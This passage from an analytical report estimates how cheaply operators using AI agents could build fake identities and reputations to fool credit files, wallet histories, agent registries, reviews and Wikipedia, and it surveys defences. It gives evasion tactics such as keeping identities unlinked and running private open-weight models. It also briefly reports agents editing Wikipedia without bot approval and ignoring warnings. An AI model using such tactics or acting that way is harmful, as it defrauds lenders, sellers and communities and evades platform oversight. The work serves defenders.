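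The operator has to pay for separate equipment to remove those stronger links. Suppose each group needs its own phone, internet connection and payment card, which together cost $500 to set up and $50 a month to run. The table combines these invented figures with the earlier examples of a fake borrower and a cheap forum account, assuming a period of 36 months and a 3% monthly closure rate.

| Identities per group | Extra cost per identity | Payoff a forum account needs to break even | Expected profit from a fake borrower |
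|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $23 | $105 | $4,670 |
| 10 | $230 | $725 | $4,460 |
| 1 | $1,610 | $4,860 | $3,080 |

Keeping the identities completely separate makes fake forum accounts far too expensive for most purposes, but fake borrowers remain profitable. The difference may be even larger in practice, because fake borrowers never need to act together. Their operator can cash them in one at a time, months apart, at different banks.

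An influence campaign loses more by keeping its identities unlinked. The hard-to-detect Telegram channels published a quarter as many story posts as the others, so an operator would need four times as many channels to publish the same number. Separate groups also can't vouch for one another without creating a link, so each has to earn all its endorsements from real people.

Some links between identities are visible only outside the platform. If all the groups use one company's AI model through the same customer account, that company can see them together, as Anthropic did with the network of about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. An operator can avoid this by running an open-weight model privately. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that even small models of this kind could keep a persona's style and opinions consistent. But the operator still needs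 a record of which identity belongs to which group, and anyone who seizes that record can identify them all.

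## Can a transaction history be manufactured?

On a public blockchain, an operator can be both payer and payee, whereas a false borrower needs a lender and a false forum member needs strangers to talk to. A blockchain is a shared ledger of payments that anyone can read. Anyone can also open a wallet, an account identified only by an address, without giving a name. The ledger lists every payment a wallet has made, with a date that nobody can change later, so the New Jersey ring's trick of backdating accounts wouldn't work there. But the ledger doesn't show whether two wallets that pay each other have the same owner.

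### Trading with yourself

Suppose an operator sends $100 back and forth between two wallets until they have made 1,000 payments. The ledger now shows $100,000 of trade, and the operator still has the $100, minus fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of payments by AI agents, puts the average fee at 1.7 cents, so this history would cost about $17. The operator can also pass the money through a thousand wallets to make the payments look like they came from a thousand buyers.

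These circular payments inflate a reputation based on counts because the operator can raise every count alone. Sending the money round again adds volume, each new wallet adds a customer, and each of those wallets can write a good review. Software can make a thousand such payments in a day. On a marketplace that kept 10% of every sale, the same false trade would cost $10,000.

Ramji and colleagues classify payments by how much they cost to fake. A payment between the operator's own wallets costs only the fee. A payment to a stranger costs the full amount, because the stranger keeps the money. The operator can't fake a payment from an honest buyer at any price. A rating that resists self-trading must therefore depend on payments to or from strangers.

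### Half a million suspect wallets

People were manufacturing wallet histories before AI agents had wallets. Many blockchain services have rewarded early users with airdrops, which are gifts of tradeable tokens to wallets with a history of using the service. Someone who builds up that history in 500 wallets can collect 500 gifts.

LayerZero, which connects different blockchains, faced this problem in May 2024. Almost 6 million wallets had used it in just over two years, according to *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024). The company's examples of Sybil activity included sending one cent back and forth between blockchains. It offered Sybil operators 15% of their tokens if they confessed within two weeks. Those it caught later would get nothing, and whoever reported them would receive 10% of their tokens. An operator who cared only about the expected number of tokens should have confessed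 unless the chance of escaping detection was better than 15%.

LayerZero then published a preliminary list of about 800,000 suspected addresses, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs identifies 800,000 potential sybil addresses in public list*. Eventually 1.28 million wallets qualified, and daily messages fell by 90% as operators left, according to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024). The 4.7 million wallets that didn't qualify weren't all fake, because LayerZero also wanted to exclude real users who were unlikely to keep using it. But the drop in messages suggests that people hoping for free tokens had produced much of the traffic.

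Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* describes how the analytics company Nansen examined 1,297,203 wallets eligible for an airdrop from Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum. The wallets' owners had already completed a "proof of humanity" check. Nansen first grouped wallets that seemed to be related, then compared their behaviour, including whom they dealt with, how much they sent and when. Analysts checked a random sample of the groups by hand.

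The first pass flagged 654,443 wallets, or 50.45%. Because many honest people use several wallets, Nansen then relaxed its rules to focus on larger, automated operations, typically with around 20 connected wallets. It finally judged 516,960 wallets, or 39.85%, to be Sybils. If Nansen was right, the humanity check had not stopped operators from qualifying with many wallets each. Some of the 137,483 wallets it later cleared belonged to small-scale "casual farmers", so operators with only a few wallets could still profit.

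Nobody can check these verdicts against the truth. Nansen keeps its method secret and gives no error rate. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) uses data from an airdrop by the crypto exchange Binance, with 23,240 confirmed Sybils among 193,701 addresses. An address counted as "confirmed" if investigators suspected it and its owner lost an appeal or never made one, so the total may include honest people who didn't notice the accusation. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) criticises projects that disqualified wallets because they appeared on an earlier project's list. It argues that a project can hardly be sure about a wallet unless it finds similar sequences of activity and regular transfers.

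Wallets run by the same operator may show no transfers between them, because money that passes through an exchange leaves no direct link. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) therefore looks for wallets that seem to follow the same script. If a computer can compress two wallets' histories much better together than separately, the histories share many patterns. An AI agent that chose each wallet's actions individually might leave fewer shared patterns than a fixed script does.

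### A public register of reputations

AI agents now buy services from one another, often from sellers they have never dealt with. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard way to record which agents deserve trust. An identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file describing it. A reputation registry stores scores from clients. A validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

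Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard went live in January 2026. It does not handle payments, so a review need not correspond to a sale. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so the owner can sell the agent's reputation along with the agent. One draft required an agent to authorise each reviewer, but Sybil attacks were still possible, according to the standard. The only relevant rule in the deployed version is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't review it, and an owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

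*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 reviews on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The validation registry was not yet in use. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The review registry summarizes an agent's reviews as a simple average, and one perfect review could lift the typical agent above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. The registry also doesn't restrict scores to between 0 and 100. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

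To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to whoever first put money in it. They flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without the flagged reviewers' reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no reviews left. Two wallets with the same first funder may have different owners, for example if a company funds its customers' wallets. But the largest groups of wallets also reused scores and labels as they moved from agent to agent, which looks automated.

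These findings show that an ERC-8004 reputation is cheap to fake, but they don't show that faking one is profitable. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, and Xiong and colleagues did not study whether false scores led anyone to lose money. The number of registered agents is also an unreliable sign of activity. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that BNB Smart Chain had 61.61% of identities but only 2.22% of reviews.

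### Anduin: ratings that start from the buyer

Ramji and colleagues asked whether payments alone could support a better rating. They worked at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of the payments they studied. Their data cover 66 million payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, from March 23 to August 26, 2026. The payments were made through x402, a system that lets software pay for a web service as part of its request. They totaled $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

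Their system, Anduin, gives each provider a separate rating for each buyer. Suppose Dana has paid a translation service $4, and another wallet has paid both that service and Quill, a provider Dana has never used. As in the earlier flow-based scores, trust can pass from Dana to Quill through the service and the wallet, up to the smallest payment along that route.

If Quill is a fraud, its operator can create the other wallet and have it pay Quill $1,000, losing only a fee. But for Quill to score, the wallet must also pay the translation service, which keeps the money. Quill scores 1 whether one wallet pays the service $1 or a thousand wallets pay it a tenth of a cent each. Ramji and colleagues proved that the false provider's score can't exceed what the operator has paid to honest providers, however many wallets the operator creates.

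The rating has three versions. Suppose one customer paid the translation service and Quill $8 each, and another paid them $1 each. In the strictest version, the two customers share Dana's $4, so Quill scores 4. In a looser one, each customer can use the $4 separately, so Quill scores 4 + 1 = 5. The "amplified" version pools the two $4 allowances and lets the bigger customer use most of the pool, so Quill scores 8. In tests, the strictest version often produced ties, and the amplified one was best at ranking the right provider first.

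To measure accuracy, the researchers took 90 days of payments and checked whether each rating could predict the next new provider a buyer would choose. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers were suitable for this test, mainly because few of the others bought anything in the following 30 days. They then simulated an attacker with a false provider and unlimited false buyers. For each rating, they calculated the lowest cost of getting that provider to the top of all 813 buyers' lists.

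| What the rating uses | Correct provider ranked first | Cost of first place on all lists | Cost of a top-ten place on all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by buyers who share a provider with Dana | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with Dana | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin's amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Ramji and colleagues write that manipulation costs 20% of the 813 buyers' total spend. This compares the attacker's cost of $8,259 with the $41,331 those buyers had spent during the 90 days, not with the $6.1 million market. The study did not estimate how much the buyers would then spend on the false provider, so the figure does not show whether the attack would be profitable.

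"23× harder" refers to the cost of an attack, not its chance of success. Reaching first place costs $8,259 in the amplified version, about 23 times the $358 it costs when the rating only counts buyers who share a provider. For a place in the top 25, the amplified version costs only 11 times as much.

An attacker can also choose which buyer to target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on that buyer's list would cost $291, or 2.3% of what the buyer had spent. If the buyer then paid the fake provider $300 and received nothing, the attacker would profit.

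The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the false provider. Like Cal in the earlier example, a patient operator can break this assumption by dealing honestly for a year, because payments from honest buyers create genuine routes to the provider.

The most accurate rating in the study counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider. It ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues left this rating out of the main cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on waiting. An operator who is already prepared to wait could make one payment a day for 90 days, at one cent plus the average fee, for only $2.43 in total.

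### AgentValve: a limit on losses

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, tried to limit how much a trusted seller can steal. In their system, one agent's trust in another is a sum of money. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along the routes from buyer to seller. In this small network, Max and everyone behind him belong to one operator:

```
HONEST BUYERS            FALSE GROUP

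Alice ──── $10 ────┐
                   ├───> Max ──── $1,000 ───> Fay, Gus, Hal ...
Clara ──── $10 ────┘
```

The operator can add 10,000 identities behind Max and let them trust one another without limit. But any payment from Alice or Clara to the false group must use one of the two $10 links, so at most $20 of their money is at risk at once. While a payment is unresolved, AgentValve reserves the trust that supports it. A complaint from the buyer destroys that trust, and a good review frees it for another payment.

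Good reviews also create trust. If Alice pays Max $10 and is satisfied, her direct link to him grows by $10. Honest buyers must therefore pay the false group before their trust in it can grow. A newcomer with no customers can buy a first link from one of the network's designated trusted members, but must permanently give up a dollar for each dollar of trust. Splitting that fee among many false identities buys no extra trust.

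In the researchers' tests, the possible loss was the same with 10,000 false identities as with one, while under two simpler rules it grew 10,000-fold. The researchers held the links from honest agents fixed, so the tests mainly confirm the mathematics. Those links can grow over time. Suppose Max does good work for Alice and Clara and charges each of them $10 a month. After three years, each link is worth $370. Max has earned $720 honestly and can now steal up to $740 in one bust-out.

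In this example, the bust-out roughly doubles what Max has earned, whereas a fraudulent borrower can take many times what it has repaid. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that their limit applies to losses at one moment, not to total losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline for complaints, the system frees the reserved trust and the seller can cheat them again.

The limit also blocks some honest payments. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, at most half of the sampled payments could go through because agents had too few links between them. In denser artificial networks, almost all payments could go through. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, far too much for the one-cent purchases typical of x402.

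### Can the operator be bound instead?

Hu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that registries such as ERC-8004 identify only a container, like a name or wallet, which keeps its reputation when an operator swaps the model, instructions or memory inside it. An operator can also build a record in hours through thousands of tiny transactions and then exploit it in one large transaction.

Anduin and AgentValve deal fairly well with rapid self-trading, because payments within a group of fake identities don't earn strangers' trust. Hu and colleagues also rely on Cheng and Friedman's proof about symmetric scores, but that proof doesn't apply to these two systems, which measure trust from a particular starting point. Neither system can detect a swapped model, but this makes little difference to a planned bust-out, since Max's operator could order the theft without changing the model. Swapping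 matters more when the operator is honest, because an upgraded agent may do worse work while keeping its predecessor's reputation.

For today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable, Hu and colleagues accept that an agent doesn't need to fear punishment if its operator does. They expect punishing operators to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person who takes the blame may have had little control. In the extreme case, an abandoned agent keeps running and there is nobody to punish.

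The extreme case matters less in deliberate fraud, because somebody usually wants the proceeds. That person is hard to find because a wallet doesn't reveal its owner's name, and open blockchains don't provide the anchor needed to bind an agent to a responsible person.

Fees and deposits can constrain an operator whom nobody can identify. The fee for a first link in AgentValve costs whoever pays it the same money, whichever model runs the agent. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. It does, but a buyer who only wants to avoid being robbed may not mind. If the operator forfeits the deposit after cheating, $500 is enough to deter a theft of $400 but not one of $5,000, however good the seller's record looks.

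## Which history-based systems would fail first?

Systems that rely on history differ so much that it helps to compare them by the same five criteria:

- the cost of adding another year to a false record
- the payoff from one betrayal
- whether an anchor ties the identity to something scarce
- how easily a defender can link identities with the same operator
- how likely the victims are to recover what they lose

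The cost, the anchor and the links mostly determine how easy a system is to fool, while the harm that follows depends mostly on the payoff and the chance of recovery. Before ranking systems, we need evidence on three everyday ones: ratings in online shops, age checks in email filtering, and editing rights on Wikipedia.

### Ratings in online shops

Amazon shows an average rating for each product and adds a "Verified Purchase" badge to a review when the reviewer bought the item there. In principle, a fake review with a badge costs at least the price of the product, but the badge can't show whether the seller privately refunded the buyer.

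UCLA Anderson Review describes research on 1,500 products whose sellers had solicited fake Amazon reviews through private Facebook pages. Unit sales rose by an average of 27.2%, even though the sellers raised their prices. Honest competitors lost market share and profits, often to worse products. The sellers bought endorsements, probably from ordinary shoppers with real purchase histories, so they didn't need to build up fake identities. Trusting reviewers because their accounts were old would not have stopped them.

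Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, according to public data reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). The review site Trustpilot removed about 4.5 million, or 7% of its total. These counts include only the fakes the companies caught, so they don't measure how many remain.

Spero (2025) reports in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* that the detection company Pangram ran its software on 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling products in July 2025 and classified 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-written. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human reviews, and 93% carried the "Verified Purchase" badge. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem for Spero's conclusion that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. Some of the 909 may come from real customers who asked a chatbot to help with the wording,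 as Spero admits, and Spero doesn't say how many human reviews had the badge.

Readers are unlikely to do better than the software. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* cites research by Yale professor Balázs Kovács, who found that people can't tell AI-written reviews from human ones. Short texts, which are common in reviews, may also fool some detectors.

Amazon's AI review summaries may give fake reviews extra influence. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do. Summarising software looks for common themes, so repetitive fakes influence the summary more than their number justifies. An operator whose agents wrote a different review each time would be harder to catch by comparing texts, but might lose some of that extra influence.

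### Old domains and clean senders

Email filters consider a sender's reputation as well as the message. Part of that reputation depends on the domain, the name after the @ sign. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), a dataset for detecting phishing emails, lists a domain's age among the useful signals. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, advises customers to block new domains for 32 days.

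An attacker can get past a rule like that by waiting, and some have waited for years. Unit 42's *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* describes the spies who hid malicious code in software made by SolarWinds. In 2018 they registered the domain that would control the code, then left it nearly idle for two years. After the attack began in 2020, the domain's traffic rose about 165-fold. Infected computers contacted the domain, so it didn't need to send email, but its age gave it the same benefit.

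Unit 42 then built a detector for domains that had been quiet for months or years and suddenly became busy. It found about 26,000 a day in September 2021. Of these, 3.8% were malicious, compared with 1.27% of newly registered domains. The detector picks out only old domains whose traffic has jumped, so these figures don't show that old domains in general are more dangerous than new ones. About three-quarters of the domains it found weren't in any worrying category, so a jump in traffic justifies a closer look but not a ban.

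Spammers can also borrow the reputation of ordinary households by sending mail through home internet connections that relay other people's traffic. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) studied this kind of spam and found that receiving servers rejected 76% of the attempts that got as far as sending a message. Filters that read the content caused 69% of the failures, and lists of bad addresses caused 30%.

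Agents do little to help age a domain, which only requires paying a renewal fee. They could help more with writing the messages. If language models make spam harder to recognise by its wording, filters will have to rely more on reputation, including age, even though age is cheap to acquire. Old email accounts are cheap too. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) found one shop advertising three-month-old accounts for less than a dollar each.

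DomainTools advises companies to flag accounts that do nothing for a long time and then suddenly become very active. Unit 42's detector uses much the same idea. This approach should catch accounts that somebody registered and left alone, but not cultivated accounts, which have been active all along.

### Five hundred edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit most pages, but reserves some for accounts with a record. According to Wikipedia's user access levels page, an account that is four days old and has made ten edits can create articles and edit lightly protected pages. After 30 days and 500 edits, it becomes "extended confirmed" and can edit pages on the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict. The software grants both levels automatically, although administrators can withdraw the higher one from someone who reached it by making many trivial edits. Becoming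 an administrator requires a long public discussion.

In May 2025 Wikipedia's editors debated whether to raise the wait for extended confirmed status, which also requires 500 edits, from 30 days to 90 in the request for comment *Extended confirmed definition* (2025). Administrators had blocked more than a third of the accounts that made 500 edits in their first month, compared with about 13% of all extended confirmed accounts. Many of the blocked accounts belonged to people Wikipedia had already banned. The median account took about a year to qualify, so qualifying quickly is a warning sign, but a patient operator wouldn't show it.

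Most voters opposed the longer wait. Some argued that anyone willing to make 500 edits and wait a month would wait another two. Others pointed out that Wikipedia's investigators link accounts by their internet addresses and similar data, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, normally deletes after 90 days. If a banned user returns and qualifies in 30 days, investigators can still use the data from the old account, but it may be gone if the user has to wait 90 days. Longer waits help a defender who keeps the logs, but on Wikipedia they could help the operator.

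Investigators can keep data on known offenders beyond the limit. But one investigator said determined operators already create accounts in bulk and often store them for years. He suggested resetting the status of accounts that had been inactive for a year, which would remove the value of idle sleeper accounts but not of those that kept editing.

Several opponents wanted to raise the number of edits instead. The editor who had proposed the longer wait replied that operators would run an automated script for longer, and that about a third of people who reach 500 edits never reach 1,000. Like other burdens that online communities place on newcomers, the higher requirement would hurt honest people more than the operators.

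Sanctions can have the same flaw. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) reports that Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles serious disputes, introduced a penalty that limits an editor to at most a third of their edits on the Arab–Israeli conflict in any 30 days. The editor must therefore make two edits on other topics for each one on the conflict. This is a real burden for a volunteer, but it only triples the work for an agent.

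The best-documented case of gaming lasted more than ten years. Grnrchst (2025), in *The article in the most languages*, traced as many as 200 Wikipedia accounts that promoted one little-known artist. Between December 2021 and June 2025, 183 accounts each made dozens of minor edits, created an article about the artist in another language, made about a dozen more edits, and disappeared. Each account looked like a harmless newcomer. But the artist eventually had articles in 335 language editions, more than any country, and people began to wonder why.

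Grnrchst then found that the main accounts shared interests and wrote nearly identical edit summaries. In 2023 and 2024, single-purpose accounts and anonymous editors based in Prague all began adding the artist's middle name. As in the simulated Telegram campaigns, the shared message exposed the group. An operator who had used those 183 accounts for 183 unrelated clients would have been much harder to find.

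*How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a journalist's report that a London PR firm had for a decade used a contractor to covertly edit Wikipedia articles for its clients. The firm said it strictly follows the rules. Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 people who each ran two or more accounts for deceptive purposes.

AI use on Wikipedia is growing quickly. In October 2025, The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by the site's volunteers, reported that the number of edits by accounts blocked for using language models was doubling about every 100 days, though stricter enforcement may explain part of the increase. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors banned AI-generated content from new and existing articles in March 2026, but still allow AI to suggest refinements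 to an editor's own writing.

Agents have also begun to edit Wikipedia on their own. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent, built with Claude and OpenClaw, that edited at a human pace in early March 2026 and wrote several articles. Volunteers recognised its AI writing style within a week, and the agent said it was an AI agent. A second suspected agent appeared later that month, connecting through home internet addresses and ignoring warnings. Editors blocked both.

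In October the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without the approval that bots need, although none of those edits was published. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation was also worried by how much effort it took to uncover the attempts. None of these agents seems to have been cultivating an account. The incident shows that agents can edit Wikipedia and that careless ones get caught, but not whether Wikipedia would catch a careful agent with a year of small corrections behind it.

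### What a month of upkeep might cost

The earlier examples assumed an upkeep cost. A rough estimate has to include the language model, network access and any money the operator must leave in an account. The figures below are assumptions chosen to give a plausible range.

Providers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a million tokens cost between 30 cents and $5 to read and between $1 and $25 to write, a range meant to cover both small open-weight models and expensive commercial ones. Suppose also that an agent posing as a Wikipedia editor makes 500 edits a year, and for each edit reads 60,000 tokens of articles, sources and notes and writes 2,000. An agent posing as a borrower needs only 60 small tasks a month, each with 20,000 tokens to read and 500 to write.

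Suppose again that network access, meaning a phone, an internet connection and a payment card, costs $500 to set up and $50 a month to run. One set serves 10 to 100 Wikipedia accounts, but at most ten borrowers. Each borrower also keeps $300 to $1,000 in deposits and accounts. The operator pays 1.5% a month in interest on this money, gets it back at the bust-out, and loses it if the identity is closed first.

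| Monthly cost per identity | Wikipedia editor | Fake borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | $0.80 to $15 | $0.40 to $7 |
| Network access | $0.50 to $5 | $5 to $50 |
| Interest on locked money | None | $4.50 to $15 |
| Total | $1.30 to $20 | $10 to $72 |

Under the cultivation condition, an operator must earn about $28 to $370 from each Wikipedia account it uses after a year to break even if 3% of accounts are closed each month, or $54 to $690 if 10% are. An operator who sells one lasting change for $300 could make a profit if costs are at the low end of either range, but not at the high end.

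Human help would affect this result more than the price of the model would. Half an hour of help a month, at a cost of $10, would raise the lowest break-even payoff from $28 to about $175. Systems with small payoffs are therefore worth attacking only if agents can work with almost no human help.

Suppose the fake borrower's identity costs $100 to set up, plus its share of the equipment, and yields $15,000 after three years. At a 3% closure rate, the expected profit is between about $2,150 and $4,440. The operator breaks even at a closure rate between 4.7% and 8.8%, compared with 11.5% in the earlier example, which left out locked money and separate equipment, so the business is less robust than it first appeared. Cheaper language models would hardly affect it, because the model accounts for no more than a tenth of the borrower's upkeep at either end of the range.

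### From easiest to hardest to fool

The ranking below is a judgement about which systems one operator with many AI agents could fool most easily. The costs come from the estimates above and the cases described earlier, and several of the other entries are educated guesses.

| Rank | System | Cost of another year | Payoff from one betrayal | Anchor | Linking identities | Recovering the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
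| 1 | Email and domain age | A renewal fee | Usually small, but large for spies | None | Fair after a jump in traffic | Poor if data is stolen |
| 2 | Wallet histories | About $6 in fees for a daily payment to oneself | A token gift, or one large fraud | None | Fair, because the ledger is public | Very poor |
| 3 | Forum age and karma | Similar to Wikipedia | Small | Sometimes a phone number | Good for the platform | Good, since staff can delete posts |
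| 4 | Wikipedia editing rights | $16 to $240 | Small | None | Fair, but weaker after 90 days | Very good, since editors can restore old text |
| 5 | Shop ratings and reviews | The price of some goods, unless a seller refunds it | Moderate | A purchase | Good for the shop | Mixed |
| 6 | Short credit files | $120 to $860, plus locked money | About $15,000 | A weakly checked Social Security number | Fair | Poor |
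| 7 | Open-source standing | Perhaps $60,000 for a half-time programmer, unknown for an agent | Usually nothing, occasionally enormous | None | Poor across unrelated projects | Good for code, poor for stolen data |
| 8 | Remote employment | Negative, because the job pays | About $62,500 in wages | A real person's identity and a delivery address | Fair, since one laptop host can expose many workers | Poor |
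| 9 | Bank accounts with live biometric checks | Low once the account is open | Large | A live face | Good for the bank | Fair if the bank freezes the money in time |

Most people would probably expect automatic age and activity gates to fail first, informal professional standing next and anchored financial records last. The table matches this order at both ends. The top four systems grant trust for things an agent can do alone: waiting, posting, editing and paying itself.

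The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment averaged nearly 300 karma points each in four months, so a moderate Reddit score doesn't take years to build. DomainTools, however, argues that high-karma accounts take years of real participation, so anyone selling them has almost certainly hijacked them. That may be true of the accounts it saw on sale.

Bank accounts with live checks would fail last because the help criminals need to open and use them is scarce. According to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, criminals can't find as many helpers and deepfakes that can pass advanced identity checks as they want. People willing to move stolen money through their own accounts are also getting scarcer, as recruits learn that they risk arrest and years of bad credit. More computing power doesn't directly produce either kind of helper.

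The middle of the table departs from the expected order because whether a record has a strong anchor seems to matter more than whether it concerns money. A wallet history is a financial record, but it comes second because nothing ties it to a person. Short credit files rank above both kinds of professional standing because their anchor is weak and no lender has to get to know the borrower. The New Jersey ring managed more than 7,000 invented borrowers, while the largest remote-work scheme described earlier used at least 80 identities, all stolen. Jia Tan needed 14 months of useful work to win over one tired maintainer.

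### Why credit may do the most damage first

Credit is a strong candidate to fail first. Criminals have already spent years cultivating false borrowers and made a profit, and one estimate puts American lenders' losses on unsecured credit alone at almost $3 billion in 2025, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting what agents might do. A fake borrower also yields far more than a Wikipedia account. If one account yields $300 after a year, an operator with the lowest costs and a 3% closure rate needs roughly two dozen to match the expected profit from one fake borrower. A criminal with capable agents and a choice of targets would presumably choose the lender.

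This argument is right about serious loss. Credit has already suffered it, and will probably continue to lose more money to cultivated identities than the other systems. Ranked by serious loss, remote employment comes next, with shop ratings close to it, because fake reviews take sales from honest sellers whom nobody will compensate. Forums and Wikipedia belong near the bottom, at least in money lost. A false edit can do harm before someone notices it, but an editor can then undo it in seconds.

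AI agents may break trust systems on volunteer-run forums before they break those used in lending. Lenders were losing money to fake borrowers before agents existed, and most of the cost of maintaining a fake borrower goes to things that a language model can't make cheaper. Lenders also charge interest, which lets them absorb a good deal of fraud and stay in business. Forum volunteers have no such income. If a tenth of their members were fake, they might have to stop promoting members automatically, even if nobody had lost money.

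A fake history on a system that is easy to fool can also help an operator fool a harder one. An old email address makes a loan application look more credible, and a busy code-hosting profile helps a fake programmer get an interview. An operator might therefore build up accounts that could never recover their own cost, because they support one that can.

The ranking of open-source standing is the least certain. It is based largely on one patient attacker, who was probably human, and nobody knows what the same work would cost an agent. If an agent could earn a maintainer's trust for a few hundred dollars a year, open-source standing would move up to third or fourth, and it could also overtake credit in how much damage a single identity can do. Wikipedia's ranking is uncertain because no one has measured how often it closes accounts that edit slowly and well. The ranking of wallet histories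 depends on what each service rewards. Bank accounts are at the bottom almost entirely because attackers lack enough faces to pass live checks, so they would move up quickly if deepfakes began to pass those checks reliably.

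## What could support or replace a long record?

Cheap upkeep changes only one term of the cultivation condition, so defenders can still change the others. They can make a false identity more expensive to start, reduce what a bust-out yields, or find and close false identities sooner. They can also ask for an anchor and rely less on the record. All of these remedies also burden honest people, and some burden newcomers most.

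### Making new accounts cost more

Because most websites verify new users by phone, a government can make false identities harder to start by restricting phone numbers. The United Kingdom has banned SIM farms, devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn (Jackson, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, 2026). The ban is part of an act that received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives guidance on the new offences and on legitimate uses. By 3 November the law was in force, according to the fraud minister.

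Russia has passed a law against registering accounts for other people, though it is too early to measure its effect. By September 2025 sellers had stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers but still sold those with numbers from other countries, according to the University of Cambridge. The effect of a national ban therefore seems limited to local numbers, so it should help most on services such as WhatsApp, where an operator needs them.

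Regulators can also put pressure on the companies that supply phone numbers. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, fined one of them for failing to stop scammers from misusing its numbers (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom fines Tismi £437,500 for failure to prevent misuse*).

A platform could make the cost of a phone number recur by texting a new code to the same number from time to time, since a one-off charge matters little over three years of upkeep. Suppose keeping a number costs $3 a month. At a 3% closure rate, the cheap forum account in the earlier example would have to yield about $235 to break even, up from $36. But one SIM card can serve accounts on hundreds of platforms, so an operator who used each number on many of them would pay much less per account. Honest users who changed their number would also need another way to get back into their accounts.

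### Checking names against a government register

American lenders can check whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number belong together. After the applicant signs a consent, the lender or its service provider submits the three details, and the Social Security Administration replies in real time. The service, called eCBSV, began in June 2020. Sam, the invented copywriter who uses a five-year-old's number, would fail this check.

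In the 2024 fiscal year, 21 organisations submitted about 58 million requests, according to the Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)*. Some of them check on behalf of many lenders, so the number of lenders using the service is probably much higher. But use has fallen, as the agency's paperwork estimates imply that it had previously expected about 76 million requests a year.

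The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 16 companies in the industry what was holding them back. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) reports that all but one complained about the fees. Ten said a bare "yes" or "no" had limited use, because a "no" could mean fraud, a typing error or a different version of the applicant's name. Eight objected to the consent rules, which some found hard to fit into a shop's credit application.

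The agency has since responded to the first two complaints. The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) cut every fee, and replies now identify which detail failed to match, according to the agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. A lender that uses all 10,000 checks in the smallest subscription pays 51 cents for each. If an average synthetic borrower costs the lender $15,000, checking every applicant covers its fees if it prevents one such loss in about 29,000 applications. The fee is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle now.

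Mismatches are a harder problem. SentiLink's undated *An analysis of eCBSV mismatches* gives a mismatch rate of 7.7%. If 0.6% of applicants are synthetic and all of them fail the check, more than nine in ten failures still have another cause. A lender that rejected everyone who failed would turn away many real customers. The agency also forbids lenders to tell applicants which detail was wrong. This stops fraudsters from learning by trial and error, but it also means honest applicants can't learn from the lender what to correct.

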